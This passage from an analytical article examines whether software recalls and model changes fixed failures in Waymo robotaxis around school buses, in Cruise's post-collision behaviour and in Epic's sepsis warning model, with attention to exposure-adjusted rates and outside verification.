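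Meanwhile, the school district in Austin had asked Waymo to stop driving at the times when children get on and off buses. This operational measure would have worked whatever the cause of the illegal passing. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email to Waymo, NHTSA asked whether the company had agreed to the request. Waymo had not agreed. It believed that its software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

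The violations continued. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports at least two dozen in Austin by late January 2026, at least four of them since the update. At least one had a different cause. On 12 January, a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up children. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), adds that five other vehicles passed the same bus. The NTSB has yet to determine the probable cause.

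The November update could hardly have prevented this, because it changed what the car does after it recognises an active school bus. Here the car was unsure, and a person gave it the wrong answer, which turned a correct stop into a violation. A safer rule might let an assistant's "no" release the car only if its own sensors detect no flashing lights or stop arm, though some cars would then wait a long time behind parked buses. Recognition may have been a problem beyond this incident. According to Lung and Carlson (2026), in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*, Waymo met the school district in December to discuss collecting data on different light patterns, which suggests the company did not regard the update as the whole solution.

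On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after the company said the update was complete. This shows that the update didn't end the problem, but not that it had no effect. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the update was complete, while about 51 weeks passed between then and the query. If 40 incidents had happened before and 60 after (invented numbers), the rate would have fallen from 4.4 a week to 1.2. Leaving out 15 weeks of school holidays raises the second figure to 1.7, still a fall of more than 60%. The number of cars and the routes they drive may also have changed, so violations per encounter with a stopped bus would be a better measure.

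Waymo's reply to the query has a similar weakness. The company says it has received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Schools were closed for the summer for part of that time, and somebody has to notice a violation to issue a citation. Still, if the cars meet thousands of school buses a week, as Waymo has said, several months of term time without a citation would be a good sign.

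The company also says its cars do better than human drivers around school buses. Human drivers in Austin used to commit more than 10,000 of these violations a year, or very roughly 5,000 in half a school year, and Waymo's cars committed two dozen in about the same length of time. At those rates, the driverless cars did better than people only if they made up more than about one in 200 of the vehicles that met a stopped bus. The district has since reduced the number of human violations, so that share would now have to be higher. Nobody outside the company can check the claim without the number of encounters.

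Waymo handled a later problem more cautiously, restricting where its cars drove before it had a fix, though only after a regulator stepped in. After some of its cars drove into active construction zones, California barred them from freeways in November 2026, and the company halted freeway driving across the country. It then issued a recall over closed freeway lanes, although the software fix wasn't ready, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

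### Cruise: what to do after a collision

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had to correct what its cars did after a crash. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle. The Cruise vehicle braked, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and then made the car pull over to clear the road, dragging her about six metres.

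Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions, so the weakness was in how the system distinguished those from collisions like this one. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed their response so that they stay where they are after such a collision. The company estimated that, without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

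An estimate per mile is more useful than a bare count because it takes exposure into account. But this one spans a factor of ten and is based on only one event. Checking the remedy on the road would also have taken a very long time, because by the 3/n rule, cars would need to drive 30 million miles without a recurrence to show that the rate is below one in 10 million miles, and 300 million miles to show that it is below one in 100 million.

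Cruise never had the chance, because California had already suspended its permit for driverless cars and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. For an event this rare, engineers have to rely on replaying the recorded collision, and many variations of it, through the new software. Some variations should make staying still the wrong choice, for instance because the car is on fire.

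### Epic: a warning of sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, whose software many American hospitals use for patient records, offers a model that estimates each patient's risk of developing sepsis. In 2021, Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays, of which 2,552 involved sepsis.

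At the alarm level Wong and colleagues examined, the model missed 67% of the sepsis cases. It raised an alarm in 18% of all hospital stays, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. They also calculated how often the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without, where guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model would give 1. The model achieved 0.63, while Epic had told hospitals to expect between 0.76 and 0.83.

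One suspected cause was that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so part of the model's apparent skill came from the doctors' own judgment. Another was that patients and treatment differ between hospitals. In 2022, Epic changed the model's input data and its definition of when sepsis begins, and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it.

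These changes fit the suspected causes. But the new definition changes which patients count as cases and when, so a score for the revised model isn't directly comparable to the old 0.63. To compare the two versions fairly, a hospital would run both on the same stays with the same definition and count only alarms that came before treatment began.

### What the four cases have in common

| | Was the cause confirmed? | Was there a target for the fix? | Did the count allow for exposure? | Who checked? |
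|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | Inferred from crash records and comparison with other makers | None published | Not yet; NHTSA has asked for the mileage | NHTSA |
| Waymo | One cause identified by the company; at least one other appeared later | None in the recall report | No | School district, NHTSA, NTSB |
| Cruise | Identified for a single crash | None published, only an estimate of recurrence without the fix | Yes, but only in that estimate | Nobody could check it in driverless service |
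| Epic | Suspected | None published | Yes, as shares of hospital stays | University researchers, for the original model |

Identifying a cause precisely didn't guarantee that the error would stop. Waymo's explanation is the most convincing of the four, but its cars kept passing stopped buses because the error had more than one cause. The company seems to have fixed the cause it found and treated the error as solved. A target such as "at most one violation in 10,000 encounters with a stopped bus" would have covered every cause, including mistakes by remote assistants.

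Outside checks were valuable even though they used cruder data than the companies have. In Austin, school buses carry cameras that film vehicles passing the stop arm, so the district could count violations that the cars might not have recorded. To turn such counts into useful rates, outsiders would need to know how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars meet, which its published mileage doesn't show, and how many miles Teslas drive with and without the update. Publishing these figures would help a company whose fix has worked.

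These four cases can't show how often corrective updates succeed. They are included because something went wrong in public, and successful repairs rarely attract an investigation. Even when there is an investigation, its outcome may not show whether the updates worked. In April 2026, NHTSA closed an inquiry into a Tesla feature that lets owners move their parked cars by smartphone, after Tesla had released several updates. According to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*, the reasons included the low number and severity of the incidents as well as the updates, and the agency noted that closing the inquiry didn't mean there was no defect.

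The cases also can't show which kind of measure works best, because each company combined several changes. Tesla made five at once, Waymo added other improvements to the update that corrected the fault, and Epic changed its data, definition and advice together. None of the three car recalls was a simple case of retraining a detector that had missed something, so they provide little evidence of how well new training data would help a car on the road detect a stop sign in fog.
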